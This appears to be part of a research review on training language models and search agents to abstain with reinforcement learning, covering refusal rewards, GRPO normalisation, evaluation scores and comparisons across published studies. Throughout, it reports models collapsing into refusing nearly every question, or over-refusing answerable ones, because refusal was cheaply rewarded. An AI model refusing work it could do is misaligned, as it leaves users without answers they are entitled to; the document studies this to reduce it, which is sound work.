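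Collapse isn't always permanent, because a rare attempt can still succeed and be reinforced. Che and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model that stopped answering by step 10, and for roughly 6,000 steps it answered the easy questions only about once in ten thousand times. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, its probability of answering them recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The three smaller models had not recovered by step 8,000. A recovery that takes thousands of steps would not help a 100-step run like those on GSM8K.

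Arora and colleagues also found complete collapse on a mathematics task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition problems with a fixed refusal reward of 0.4, using RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model ended up abstaining on every training problem. They then replaced the average reward with an objective whose gradient doesn't vanish when the model nearly always refuses. With that objective, the model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

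This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vanishing gradient, because the new objective also changes which behaviour is best. The objective is the log probability of succeeding, weighted by 1 − *c*, plus the log probability of not making an error, weighted by *c*, where *c* is the refusal reward. For a question with a fixed success rate *p* below *c*, the best policy is to attempt it a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With a refusal reward of 0.4 and a success rate of 0.1, that is two-thirds of the time, whereas the ordinary reward favours never attempting it. So the new objective would produce more attempts even if gradients never vanished.

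### Does it matter that refusing is less work?

Answering may take a long search or proof, while refusing takes a few words. In their work on search agents, Zhang and colleagues argue that this difference in effort naturally biases models towards what they call lazy refusal. They don't isolate this effect in their main experiments. Their remedy is to lower the refusal reward, which should reduce refusals whatever caused them, so its success doesn't confirm their explanation.

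The rewards in these experiments don't penalize extra steps, so the length of an attempt doesn't directly lower the model's reward, but it can indirectly. An attempt with ten steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only about 60% of the time, though the success rate already includes this effect. A long task may also take more practice to improve at, which would make the model more likely to settle on refusing before it learns to answer.

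The way the update is calculated may also contribute. Some versions of GRPO average each response's update over its length, so each word of a five-word refusal gets a hundred times the weight of each word in a 500-word solution with the same advantage. This would speed up training's effect on refusals, whether it is reinforcing or discouraging them. Bottman and Oblomkov averaged over all the words in a batch instead, so this can't explain the collapse in their runs.

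Arora and colleagues' maze task comes closer to a test. A small neural network could try to reach a goal within 50 moves or go to a safe square, which always had a clear, easy path to it. Hitting a wall or running out of moves counted as an error. When trained with RLOO, the network ended up always choosing the safe square at every fixed reward they tried of 0.3 or more. But the goal was further away and harder to reach than the safe square, and they didn't vary the effort separately from the chance of success.

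Models can collapse even when abstaining saves little or no effort. Arora and colleagues also trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where the safe outcome was to reach the turn limit without hitting a mine or clearing the board. This takes at least as many turns as winning. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for the safe outcome, RLOO produced a model that never won, while a model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% of its games. Che and colleagues' models also collapsed, on factual questions that needed only short answers.

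None of these experiments settles whether extra effort makes collapse more likely. A clean test would lengthen the attempts while keeping their success rate the same.

### Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny reward act like a large one

The division by the group's standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out, can greatly increase the effect of a small refusal reward. Take a group of *G* samples with one refusal, which earns *a*, and *G* − 1 wrong answers, which earn 0. The mean is *a*/*G*, so the refusal lies *a*(*G* − 1)/*G* above it. The standard deviation is *a*√(*G* − 1)/*G*. The advantage of the refusal is therefore

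$$A_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{a(G-1)/G}{a\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The refusal reward cancels, so the advantage of about 3.9, or √15, found earlier for a group of 16 is the same whether refusing earns 0.05, 0.9 or 1. If the refusal reward were exactly zero, all the rewards would be equal and the advantage would be zero, but even a tiny positive reward produces the full advantage.

The same cancellation discourages refusing when the other 15 answers are all correct, but it is no longer exact when the group contains both correct and wrong answers.

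| Group of 16 | Advantage of refusing, reward 0.05 | Advantage of refusing, reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal, 15 wrong | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| 1 refusal, 1 correct, 14 wrong | −0.06 | +2.5 |
| 1 refusal, 15 correct | −3.9 | −3.9 |

With a refusal reward of 0.05, a single correct answer changes training from strongly encouraging refusal to very weakly discouraging it. The suppression is therefore greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong. All 15 attempts fail 46% of the time on a question with a 5% success rate, and 21% of the time when the success rate is 10%.

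The large advantage in those groups outweighs the small negative advantages in the others. A refusal reward of 0.05 should set the break-even success rate at 5%, but a lone refusal in a group of 16 has a positive advantage, averaged over all possible outcomes, until the success rate reaches about 16%. High refusal rewards shift the break-even rate down instead. At a reward of 0.95, a lone refusal has a negative average advantage once the success rate passes about 84%, rather than 95%.

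The distortion is larger near collapse, when the model rarely answers. Che and colleagues consider a group of 16 responses with one answer and 15 refusals. The answer's advantage is +3.9 if it is correct and −3.9 if it is wrong, so its average advantage is (2*p* − 1)√15, where *p* is the probability that it is correct. On average, training therefore reinforces the answer only if *p* is above one half, whatever the refusal reward.

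If a model gets a question right 30% of the time and the refusal reward is 0.05, answering earns six times as much as refusing on average. But a lone answer among 15 refusals has an expected advantage of about −1.5, so training pushes the model to stop answering. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the expected advantage would be +0.23. Zhang and colleagues normalised rewards within each group, which may help explain why the search agents they trained collapsed at a refusal reward of 0.05.

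The figures for lone refusals are calculations, not results from a training run. Che and colleagues tested their result for lone answers, but only by training a four-parameter switch between answering and refusing on top of a frozen language model. Once answers were rare, raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 4 or 9 didn't change the push, as predicted.

The division can also favour attempts over refusals. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated its effect on their logic task, using the model's measured success rate on each of about 1,000 problems. The model's attempts succeeded 77% of the time, so many groups contained only valid attempts and safe claims. When a valid attempt earns only slightly more than the safe claim, the rewards in such a group are close together, and dividing by their small spread strongly reinforces the attempts. They calculate that with the division, training would favour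 attempts whenever a valid one earned more than the safe claim. Without it, a valid attempt would have to earn about 1.3 times as much as the safe claim. They trained no models with the division, so this prediction is untested.

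## How do the three strategies compare on the same model and task?

Most of the experiments so far tested only one method each, on different models and questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran all three on a single model in *To Answer or to Abstain*, as baselines for their own adaptive refusal reward.

### One search agent, trained five ways

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working as a search agent. It could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, read the five best-matching passages of about 100 words each, and search again, for up to 20 turns. Its instructions allowed it to reply "not enough information".

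The questions are multi-hop, so the agent has to find one fact before it can look for the next. For example, one question asks what happened to the Curonians who lived in the area where Erich Zakowski was born. The agent has to find out that Zakowski was born in East Prussia, and then that the Soviet Union expelled the Curonians who had stayed there. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue, the hardest of the three. They used only 2Wiki and MuSiQue questions for reinforcement learning.

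Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled the model's attempts at the training questions and removed questions it always or never solved, because a group of identical rewards provides no training signal for GRPO. They then drew 5,000 questions from the rest. The filter also removed the questions where refusing is most clearly right, so the agents trained with a fixed reward had to learn to abstain by training on questions that the model could sometimes solve.

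Each GRPO group had 16 attempts. The methods using unanswerable questions and fixed refusal rewards were each run both from scratch and from a cold start, in which the model first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. Together with supervised refusals, that makes five kinds of agent. The table gives plain averages over the three test sets, in percent except for the last column. Wrong answers are the remainder after correct answers and abstentions.

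| Training | Setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusals | None | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.530 |
| | 10% of data | 52.5 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 59.3 | 0.555 |
| | 20% | 51.2 | 35.7 | 13.1 | 59.5 | 0.548 |
| | 30% | 50.5 | 38.8 | 10.7 | 57.0 | 0.534 |
| Unanswerable questions, from scratch | None | 47.2 | 52.3 | 0.5 | 47.4 | 0.473 |
| | 20% of questions | 42.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 57.8 | 0.487 |
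| | 30% | 30.5 | 17.3 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 0.394 |
| Unanswerable questions, cold start | None | 54.4 | 45.4 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 0.545 |
| | 30% | 55.7 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 0.562 |
| Fixed reward, from scratch | 0 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 | 50.0 | 0.496 |
| | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Fixed reward, cold start | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.9 | 0.556 |
| | 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 64.9 | 0.553 |
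| | 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 0.561 |
| | 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 75.0 | 0.550 |
| | 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 74.7 | 0.540 |

The starting point mattered as much as the method. A fixed reward of 0.05 ruined the agent trained from scratch, which is consistent with the earlier account of group normalisation. An agent trained from scratch with a reward of 0.2 did hardly better, abstaining on 92.1% of questions and answering none correctly. With the same 0.2 reward, an agent trained from a cold start still answered almost half of the questions correctly.

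Unanswerable questions show the opposite pattern. When training started from scratch, a 30% mix of these questions made the agent abstain on over half of the test questions, but from a cold start it abstained on only 1.8%. The cold start trained the agent only on successful searches, which left it with too few refusals for later training to reinforce. A fixed reward probably overcomes this more easily because it rewards refusals on every question, not only the unanswerable ones.

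### What RA-F1 rewards

Zhang and colleagues rank their agents by reliability-aware F1, or RA-F1, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision:

$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{2\times\text{accuracy}\times\text{precision}}{\text{accuracy}+\text{precision}}.$$

An agent that never abstains has equal accuracy and precision, so its RA-F1 is simply its accuracy. If the agent abstains on a share *r* of the questions, its precision is its accuracy divided by 1 − *r*, and the formula reduces to

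$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-r/2}.$$

Abstaining on a question therefore has the same effect on the score as a wrong answer to a question that counts half as much. One more abstention raises the score if the agent's chance of answering correctly is below half of its current RA-F1. For an agent with a score of 0.55, that is about 0.28. So RA-F1 has its own break-even rate, which nobody chose and which is fairly low.

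A score with a low break-even rate favors agents that always answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) used RA-F1 to compare search agents on seven question sets, and an agent that never abstained scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. A system in which several copies of the model debate the retrieved documents had the best precision, 55.7%, but abstained on 66% of the questions and had an RA-F1 of 28.3.

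### How many correct answers each method gave up

The next table uses the accounting from the start of the report, which is more informative than a single score. For each method, it compares an agent with the same kind of agent trained without refusals, unanswerable questions or a refusal reward. The last column shows the share of added abstentions that replaced a correct answer, assuming the agent's skill stayed the same.

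| Training | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Correct answers lost (points) | Share of abstentions that cost a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusals, 10% | 10.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Supervised refusals, 30% | 8.2 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Unanswerable, from scratch, 20% | 24.1 | 4.7 | 16% |
| Unanswerable, from scratch, 30% | 35.0 | 16.7 | 32% |
| Fixed reward 0.05, from scratch | 48.9 | 49.3 | 50% |
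| Fixed reward 0.2, cold start | 16.3 | 6.4 | 28% |
| Fixed reward 0.4, cold start | 24.3 | 8.3 | 25% |
| Fixed reward 0.8, cold start | 30.3 | 12.6 | 29% |

If the agents abstained at random, about half of their refusals would replace correct answers, since their precision started at 47% to 56%. Every method did better than this except the fixed reward from scratch, where the agent refused everything.

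Supervised refusals at 10% of the data performed far better than Zhang and colleagues' assessment suggests. The agent avoided about 20 wrong answers for each correct one it lost, compared with 2.5 for a fixed reward of 0.2. Part of that advantage comes from abstaining less. An agent that declines only 11% of the questions can limit itself to those it would most clearly get wrong. Agents tend to lose more correct answers per abstention as they decline more, as happened when the share of unanswerable questions in the data rose from 20% to 30%.

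Tripling the share of refusals in the supervised data, from 10% to 30%, also did little to raise abstention, which stayed between 10.7% and 13.1%. The 30% version gave fewer correct and more wrong answers than either of the others. If the agent had simply imitated the frequency of refusals, it would have abstained much more often as their share grew. Presumably it learned to refuse when it recognised some feature of the searches that ended in refusal, such as passages that never mention what it was looking for, and more examples of the same kind didn't teach it to refuse in other cases. Whatever the reason, adding more refusals of this sort won't greatly reduce errors. Going from supervised refusals at 10% to a fixed reward of 0.2 avoids another 9.3 wrong answers in every 100 questions but gives up another 3.7 correct ones.

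A strategy can lose few correct answers per abstention and still perform worse overall if the agent's baseline was weak. Training from scratch with 20% unanswerable questions lost fewer correct answers per abstention than any fixed reward did, but the resulting agent answered 42.5% of questions correctly and 28.2% wrongly. The cold-start agent with a reward of 0.2 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

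### The agent abstained most where it was fairly good

The averages hide large differences between the test sets. This table shows how a fixed reward of 0.2 changed the cold-start agent's results on each set.

| Test set | Correct with no refusal reward | Abstained at 0.2 | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2% | 19.5% | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| 2Wiki | 59.1% | 40.0% | 24.6 | 12.4 |
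| HotpotQA | 67.4% | 12.1% | 10.1 | 1.7 |

The agent abstained twice as often on 2Wiki, where it had been right 59.1% of the time, as on MuSiQue, where it had been least accurate. This suggests that it did not decline questions according to its chance of success.

The best policy also depends on how the agent's success rate varies between questions, though. Suppose it nearly always solves some 2Wiki questions and nearly always fails others. It should then refuse all the questions it nearly always fails, and it may refuse more than it would on a harder set where its chances are moderate on every question. The results give this some support. The agent avoided about two-thirds of its errors on 2Wiki but less than a quarter of those on MuSiQue, so its failures seem to have been easier to identify on 2Wiki.

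But the agent also abstained too often. About a third of the added abstentions on 2Wiki replaced a correct answer, although with a refusal reward of 0.2 the agent should decline only questions that it would get right less than a fifth of the time. The share was 14% on HotpotQA, which contributed no questions to the reinforcement learning.

Supervised refusals were also unevenly spread across the test sets, but the result was much better. At 10% of the data, the agent abstained on 22.8% of 2Wiki questions, 5.8% of MuSiQue and 4.1% of HotpotQA. On 2Wiki, it avoided 22.5 points of wrong answers and lost 0.3 points of correct ones. Most of the method's benefit comes from this one test set, so the result might have been much weaker on other questions.

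By contrast, the agent trained from scratch with a 30% mix of unanswerable questions abstained more on harder datasets, at 75.1% of questions on MuSiQue, 44.9% on 2Wiki and 36.7% on HotpotQA. The hidden break-even rate may explain this. Under the reward that Shi, Zhao and Song used, a 30% mix puts that rate at 43%. The agent trained without unanswerable questions got 27.4% of MuSiQue, 52.1% of 2Wiki and 62.0% of HotpotQA right, so only its MuSiQue success rate was below break-even. A 20% mix lowers the break-even rate to 25%, just under that agent's success rate on MuSiQue, and abstention on MuSiQue fell to 47.1% with this mix.

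A different scoring rule for refusals would change these thresholds, so the match is suggestive at best. It is consistent with an agent that learned more about how hard a question looked than about whether the question was answerable.

### Did the fixed reward get the behaviour it paid for?

When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the refusal reward is the break-even rate, so refusing scores better on average only when the chance of answering correctly is below it. By this rule, the cold-start agent trained with a refusal reward of 0.2 was too cautious. On the test questions, it would have averaged 0.536 per question, with 0.488 from correct answers and 0.2 × 0.239 from refusals. The agent trained with no refusal reward would have averaged slightly more under the same scoring, at 0.554.

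With a refusal reward of 0.8, the agent instead answered too often. If it had followed the rule, its precision would have been above 80%, but it was 74.7%, and on MuSiQue it was 57.0%. The agent would have earned 0.779 per question, slightly less than the 0.8 from refusing everything. A developer who chose 0.8 because a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good would have been better off without the agent.

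The middle settings worked as intended, at least on average. Agents trained with refusal rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 earned 0.604 and 0.691 per question, well above both the agent that hardly ever refuses and one that always refuses. All of these totals are for the test questions. They would be somewhat different for the training questions, which exclude those the model always or never solved.

The abstention rate also rose unevenly with the reward, by 23 points between rewards of 0 and 0.2 but by only 2 points between 0.6 and 0.8. A developer tuning the reward by trial and error would therefore find that adjustments have much more effect at low values.

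### The winner depends on the score

The cold-start agent with 30% unanswerable questions has the highest RA-F1 of these baselines, at 0.562, and the agent with a fixed refusal reward of 0.4 has almost the same score, at 0.561. But the first agent abstains on under 2% of the questions and gets 42.5% wrong, while the second abstains on a third and gets 19.3% wrong.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses another combined score for search agents. It adds precision, weighted by the share of questions that the agent answers, to accuracy, weighted by the share that it declines (*r*). The sum equals accuracy times (1 + *r*). The table applies this score and the net score that Artificial Analysis uses to Zhang and colleagues' averages.

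| Agent | RA-F1 | Liu and colleagues' score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, no refusal reward | 0.556 | 0.559 | 11.6 |
| Unanswerable 30%, cold start | 0.562 | 0.567 | 13.2 |
| Supervised refusals, 10% | 0.555 | 0.582 | 15.9 |
| Fixed reward 0.4, cold start | 0.561 | 0.628 | 27.6 |
| Fixed reward 0.6, cold start | 0.550 | 0.622 | 29.7 |
| Fixed reward 0.8, cold start | 0.540 | 0.614 | 29.3 |

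The agents' RA-F1 scores are nearly the same, but the fixed rewards are well ahead on the other two scores. None of the three is the correct score, because each depends on an assumption about how bad a wrong answer is. That assumption is most explicit in the net score, which counts a wrong answer as exactly as harmful as a correct one is useful.

The best strategy depends on how much harm a developer thinks a wrong answer does, relative to the benefit of a correct one. If this ratio is below about 0.38, the agent trained with unanswerable questions comes first. Above that, a fixed refusal reward of 0.4 is best, then 0.6 from a ratio of about 0.6, and 0.8 from about 1.5. Above 3.2, refusing every question beats every agent in the comparison. Supervised refusals don't win at any ratio, although at their closest they trail by only about a point.

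For this model and task, a fixed refusal reward after a cold start is the strongest of the three simple methods whenever errors are a serious concern. It is also the only one that offers a meaningful range of behaviour, but unlike the other two, it fails completely if training begins from the wrong starting point.

### Small differences mean little

An agent trained with 0% unanswerable questions and an agent trained with a refusal reward of 0 both get ordinary reinforcement learning, so their runs should be the same. Their accuracies were 54.4% and 55.2% from a cold start, and 47.2% and 49.3% from scratch. On 2Wiki alone, the two agents trained from scratch differed by 4.2 points.

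Differences of a point or two between methods could therefore be chance, including the 1.3-point gain in accuracy from unanswerable questions after a cold start and the half-point loss from supervised refusals. Supervised refusals would still look worthwhile if the true loss were 2.5 points, because the agent would have avoided more than three wrong answers for each correct one it gave up. The large effects, such as the collapse when training from scratch and the 16 points of errors avoided at a reward of 0.2, are well outside this range.

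The paired runs may also differ because only some of the agents were rewarded for their citations. In Zhang and colleagues' recipe for their adaptive reward, a judge model scores the agent's citations as well. The agent is rewarded for citing passages that cover the evidence it needed and penalized for citing irrelevant ones, and the coverage reward has more weight than the reward for the answer itself. The results for a fixed reward of 0 match those with the adaptive reward switched off to three decimal places, so these are almost certainly the same runs, and the fixed-reward agents probably had the citation reward too. The agents trained on unanswerable questions have separate controls and may not have had it.

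If the fixed-reward agents did receive a reward for searching well, they could earn it even when they refused. They would then have less incentive to refuse without searching properly than under a plain three-valued reward, so the cold-start results might slightly overstate how well the fixed reward works.

### Which correct answers were lost?

The difference between two accuracies shows only the net loss of correct answers. An agent that loses 0.5 points may have wrongly refused 0.5% of the questions, or it may have wrongly refused 5% and learned to solve another 4.5%. When Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch with 10% unanswerable questions mixed in, abstention rose by 5.5 points and accuracy rose by 1.1, but some of those abstentions probably still replaced correct answers.

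The direct check is to make the agent answer the questions it declined. Other researchers have done something similar by giving the declined questions to a different agent. Liu and colleagues gave the questions that their 7-billion-parameter agent declined to an agent trained only to be correct, which failed all five attempts on 76.7% of them and solved the rest at least once. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary search agent correctly answered 22% of the questions that their 7-billion-parameter agent refused. These figures are for more elaborate methods than the three baselines, which lack comparable figures.

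Some refusals that count against an agent are reasonable. One MuSiQue question asks for the miles of highway in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted the person to whom an edict was addressed. The reference answer is 140 miles. An agent trained with the adaptive reward worked out that the city was Nanjing and found the right passage, but it could not have looked up the answer because the number was missing from the copy of Wikipedia it was searching, where the sentence reads "there are of highways". The agent considered an estimate of 210 miles, then replied that it did not have enough information.

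### The ranking may not travel

Liu and colleagues used the same model, a similar copy of Wikipedia and the same three question sets plus a fourth, but supervised refusals did far worse in their tests. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 51.5% with prompting alone to 24.5%, while precision rose to 68.0%. Those figures imply that the agent abstained on about 64% of the questions, and that correct answers fell by 27 percentage points while wrong ones fell by 37. On 2Wiki, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 14.5%.

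Differences in training data probably explain much of why supervised refusals were the least damaging method in one comparison and the most damaging in another. Liu and colleagues had the model attempt each question several times and made refusal the training target when every attempt was wrong. For a model that gets about half of such questions wrong, that rule can produce a much larger share of refusals than the 10% to 30% that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

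The result of training with a fixed refusal reward from scratch also varies between setups. Liu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a constant reward of 0.5 for refusing, with no cold start. It abstained on 53.1% of the questions and got 30.6% right, compared with 45.1% right under ordinary training. The model over-refused heavily but did not collapse. Yang and colleagues found a result between heavy over-refusal and collapse with a 7-billion-parameter agent and a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers. When they normalised rewards within each group, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps.

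An agent's abstention can also depend on the conditions of the test. Zhang and colleagues released an agent that had learned to abstain through the adaptive reward. When Yang and colleagues tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted, it never explicitly refused. But they allowed it four searches, and in 59.6% of these cases it had used all four and was asking for a fifth, so it may not have been close to giving up. The Hugging Face model card, *AWA-RL*, describes only this agent, so anyone repeating the test on the baselines will probably have to train them again.

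Searching repeatedly may make a model less likely to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features that were newer than the documents they could search. In 30 of the 40 configurations tested, allowing up to two extra rounds of search significantly reduced how often the model stated that it lacked the answer to these questions. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. None of these models was trained with the methods compared here, but the result suggests that a ranking from a 20-turn search agent may not hold for a system that searches once or a model that answers from memory.

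## Why do some fixed rewards work while others collapse?

Search agents trained from scratch stopped answering when the refusal reward was only 0.05. TruthRL (Wei et al., ICML 2026) has a break-even rate of 0.5 and no cold start, yet its main model still answers three-quarters of its test questions.

### A fixed reward that worked

Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, the set of factual questions they also used for their R-Tuning baseline, with up to 50 web pages per question. In separate runs, they changed the refusal reward to −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows results on CRAG, and some columns are calculated from the published scores.

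| Training | Break-even rate | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Binary reward | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Refusal reward −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Refusal reward 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Refusal reward 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

With a refusal reward of 0, wrong answers fell by more than half and accuracy rose by almost 8 points. The rise in accuracy comes from reinforcement learning in general, since the binary reward raised accuracy even more. TruthRL abstained on 23.8 more questions per 100 than the binary-reward model, and gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer correct ones. About 16% of the added abstentions therefore replaced correct answers.

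Raising the refusal reward from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 abstentions per 100 questions and removed 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones. If the model's skill stayed the same, it had been getting about 63% of those questions right. That lies between the two break-even rates, so the model should answer these questions at a reward of 0 and decline them at 0.5. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because it added 8.6 abstentions per 100 questions on questions with a success rate of only 13%, which the model should already have declined at −0.5.

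Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But they rank the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which counts a refusal as zero, just as the neutral reward does. If a refusal is worth 0.5 instead, the model trained with that reward scores higher, at 0.52 per question against 0.49 for the neutral one. If a refusal is worth −0.5, the neutral model still scores higher, at 0.25 against 0.23.

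To explain why abstention settled at a moderate level, they sorted the GRPO groups into two types. In groups with only refusals and wrong answers, a refusal always has a positive advantage, and the share of refusals rose during training. The other groups contained a refusal and at least one correct answer. These groups discourage refusing if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, and their share of refusals fell.

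This split shows that a fixed reward can favour answering some questions and refusing others, but it doesn't explain why the effect on one group didn't spread to the other. The reward also favoured answering the easy questions and refusing the hard ones in Che and colleagues' question mix, but their models stopped answering both.

TruthRL's refusals stayed fairly selective. On a subset of CRAG where almost no method found the right answer, the model declined 84.5% of the questions. On GSM8K, it declined only 2.7% of the problems, compared with 91% for the R-Tuning baseline, and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

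A more direct check for over-refusal is to see how the starting model answered the questions that the trained model declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, after retraining TruthRL with three models on three sets of factual questions, without documents. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the declined questions, so about 16% of the refusals replaced a correct answer.

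### The same reward with a different checker

Wei and colleagues produced one collapse when they kept the neutral refusal reward but replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model got no questions right, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the rest.

The break-even rule suggests that a fixed reward can collapse when the checker rejects correct answers. For example, one CRAG question asks how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence explaining that she has never won it, and the model answered "0". A language model used as the checker accepted this answer, but a program that compares the two strings would reject it. If a checker accepts only a share *s* of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, a model with a success rate of *p* is rewarded as if its rate were *sp*.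 Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the questions it attempted. If the checker rejected 40% of its correct answers, its apparent success rate would be 32%, below the break-even rate of 50%.

Wei and colleagues don't report how often the rule-based checker was wrong, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Still, this is one of the few comparisons in which a single change to the set-up made a working run collapse.

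### Four refusal rewards on medical questions

Jha and colleagues tried a range of refusal rewards on two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. They trained both models on roughly 8,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. As in TruthRL, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1.

| Refusal reward | Break-even rate | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen3: correct, wrong, abstained |
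|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted and Qwen3 on 71%. Granite's abstention jumped from 7% to 78% as the break-even rate rose above 48%. Qwen3's starting success rate was above all four break-even rates, and it always answered more than half of the questions.

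This is a good match, but Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. A measured rate near 50% could easily be off by 10 points, so Granite's 48% can't be distinguished from the break-even rate of 50%. The difference between 7% and 78% abstention is far too large to be noise, but smaller differences, such as those between Qwen3's accuracies at the three lowest rewards, may be noise.

Granite also lost very little reward by refusing every question when refusals earned 0.3. It earned 0.30 per question, while answering everything would have earned about −0.02. If it had attempted only the 21% of questions that it answered when refusals earned 0, with the same accuracy, it would have earned about 0.33. A model that never answers is useless to a user, but for a model this weak, refusing everything earned almost as much reward as any other behaviour would have.

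Qwen3 gained much more from choosing its refusals. At the same reward it earned about 0.50 per question, compared with 0.30 for refusing everything.

### Adding supervised refusals first

Granite behaved differently on MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers. It abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and never abstained after training with a refusal reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. At that starting rate, only about one group of eight responses in 400 would contain a refusal for GRPO to reinforce.

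That is probably part of the reason. But the break-even rate was 37.5%, and Granite already solved 46% of the problems before training and 66% after it, so answering earned more than refusing on average. A run with a higher refusal reward would have tested the explanation better, but Jha and colleagues don't report one for this set-up.

They then tried fine-tuning Granite on refusals, using R-Tuning labels, before the reinforcement learning. With this step, abstention on MATH rose with the reward, from 5% at −0.95 to 44% at −0.5, 81% at −0.25 and 98% at 0.25. At the lowest rewards, Granite attempted more than 90% of the problems and got 26% to 35% of its attempts right. Abstention passed 50% between rewards of −0.5 and −0.25, which have break-even success rates of 25% and 37.5%. This is about where Granite's own success rate would put it.

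However, the supervised refusal stage made the model much worse at solving problems. Granite solved 66% of them after reinforcement learning alone, but at most 32% with the supervised stage added. Over-refusal can't explain most of that loss, because the score was this low even at rewards where the model rarely abstained.

Jha and colleagues also tried replacing a random 30% of the target answers with refusals. At a reward of −0.5 on MATH, this version solved 35% of the problems and got 26% wrong, compared with 21% and 34% for R-Tuning labels. This is surprising, because R-Tuning labels are based on the model's own errors. Jha and colleagues suggest that the R-Tuning labels contained too many refusals, since the model refused about 60% of the time after supervised training on them and about 30% after training on the random labels. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of which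 answers were replaced from the effect of how many were. On the medical questions, R-Tuning labels gave more correct answers than random labels at all three rewards tested with both, for example 47% against 39% at −0.25. They gave fewer wrong answers at −0.5 but more at −0.25 and 0.

The medical questions allow a comparison of three starting points at the same rewards. The table shows how often Granite abstained.

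| Training before reinforcement learning | Reward −0.5 | Reward −0.25 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised refusals | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| Random refusal labels | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| R-Tuning labels | 4% | 8% | 7% |

With R-Tuning labels, abstention hardly changed with the refusal reward and was still only 5% at a reward of 0.1. This is hard to explain, especially if the model had refused most questions just before reinforcement learning began. Granite's success rate may have been so close to the break-even rate that training pushed only weakly in either direction, and small differences determined the outcome. At a refusal reward of 0, the three final models behaved very differently but earned similar rewards per question (0.09, −0.01 and 0.01).

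### The published runs on one scale

The next table compares each model's success rate on the questions it attempts with the break-even rates that researchers tried. It includes *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH. An asterisk marks a success rate measured after ordinary reinforcement learning because the starting rate isn't available.

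| Run | Success rate | Break-even rates | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, with documents | 0.53 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 15%, 24%, 34% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite, medical | 0.48 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.65 | 0%, 7%, 78%, 100% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3, medical | 0.71 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.65 | 0%, 6.5%, 16%, 41% |
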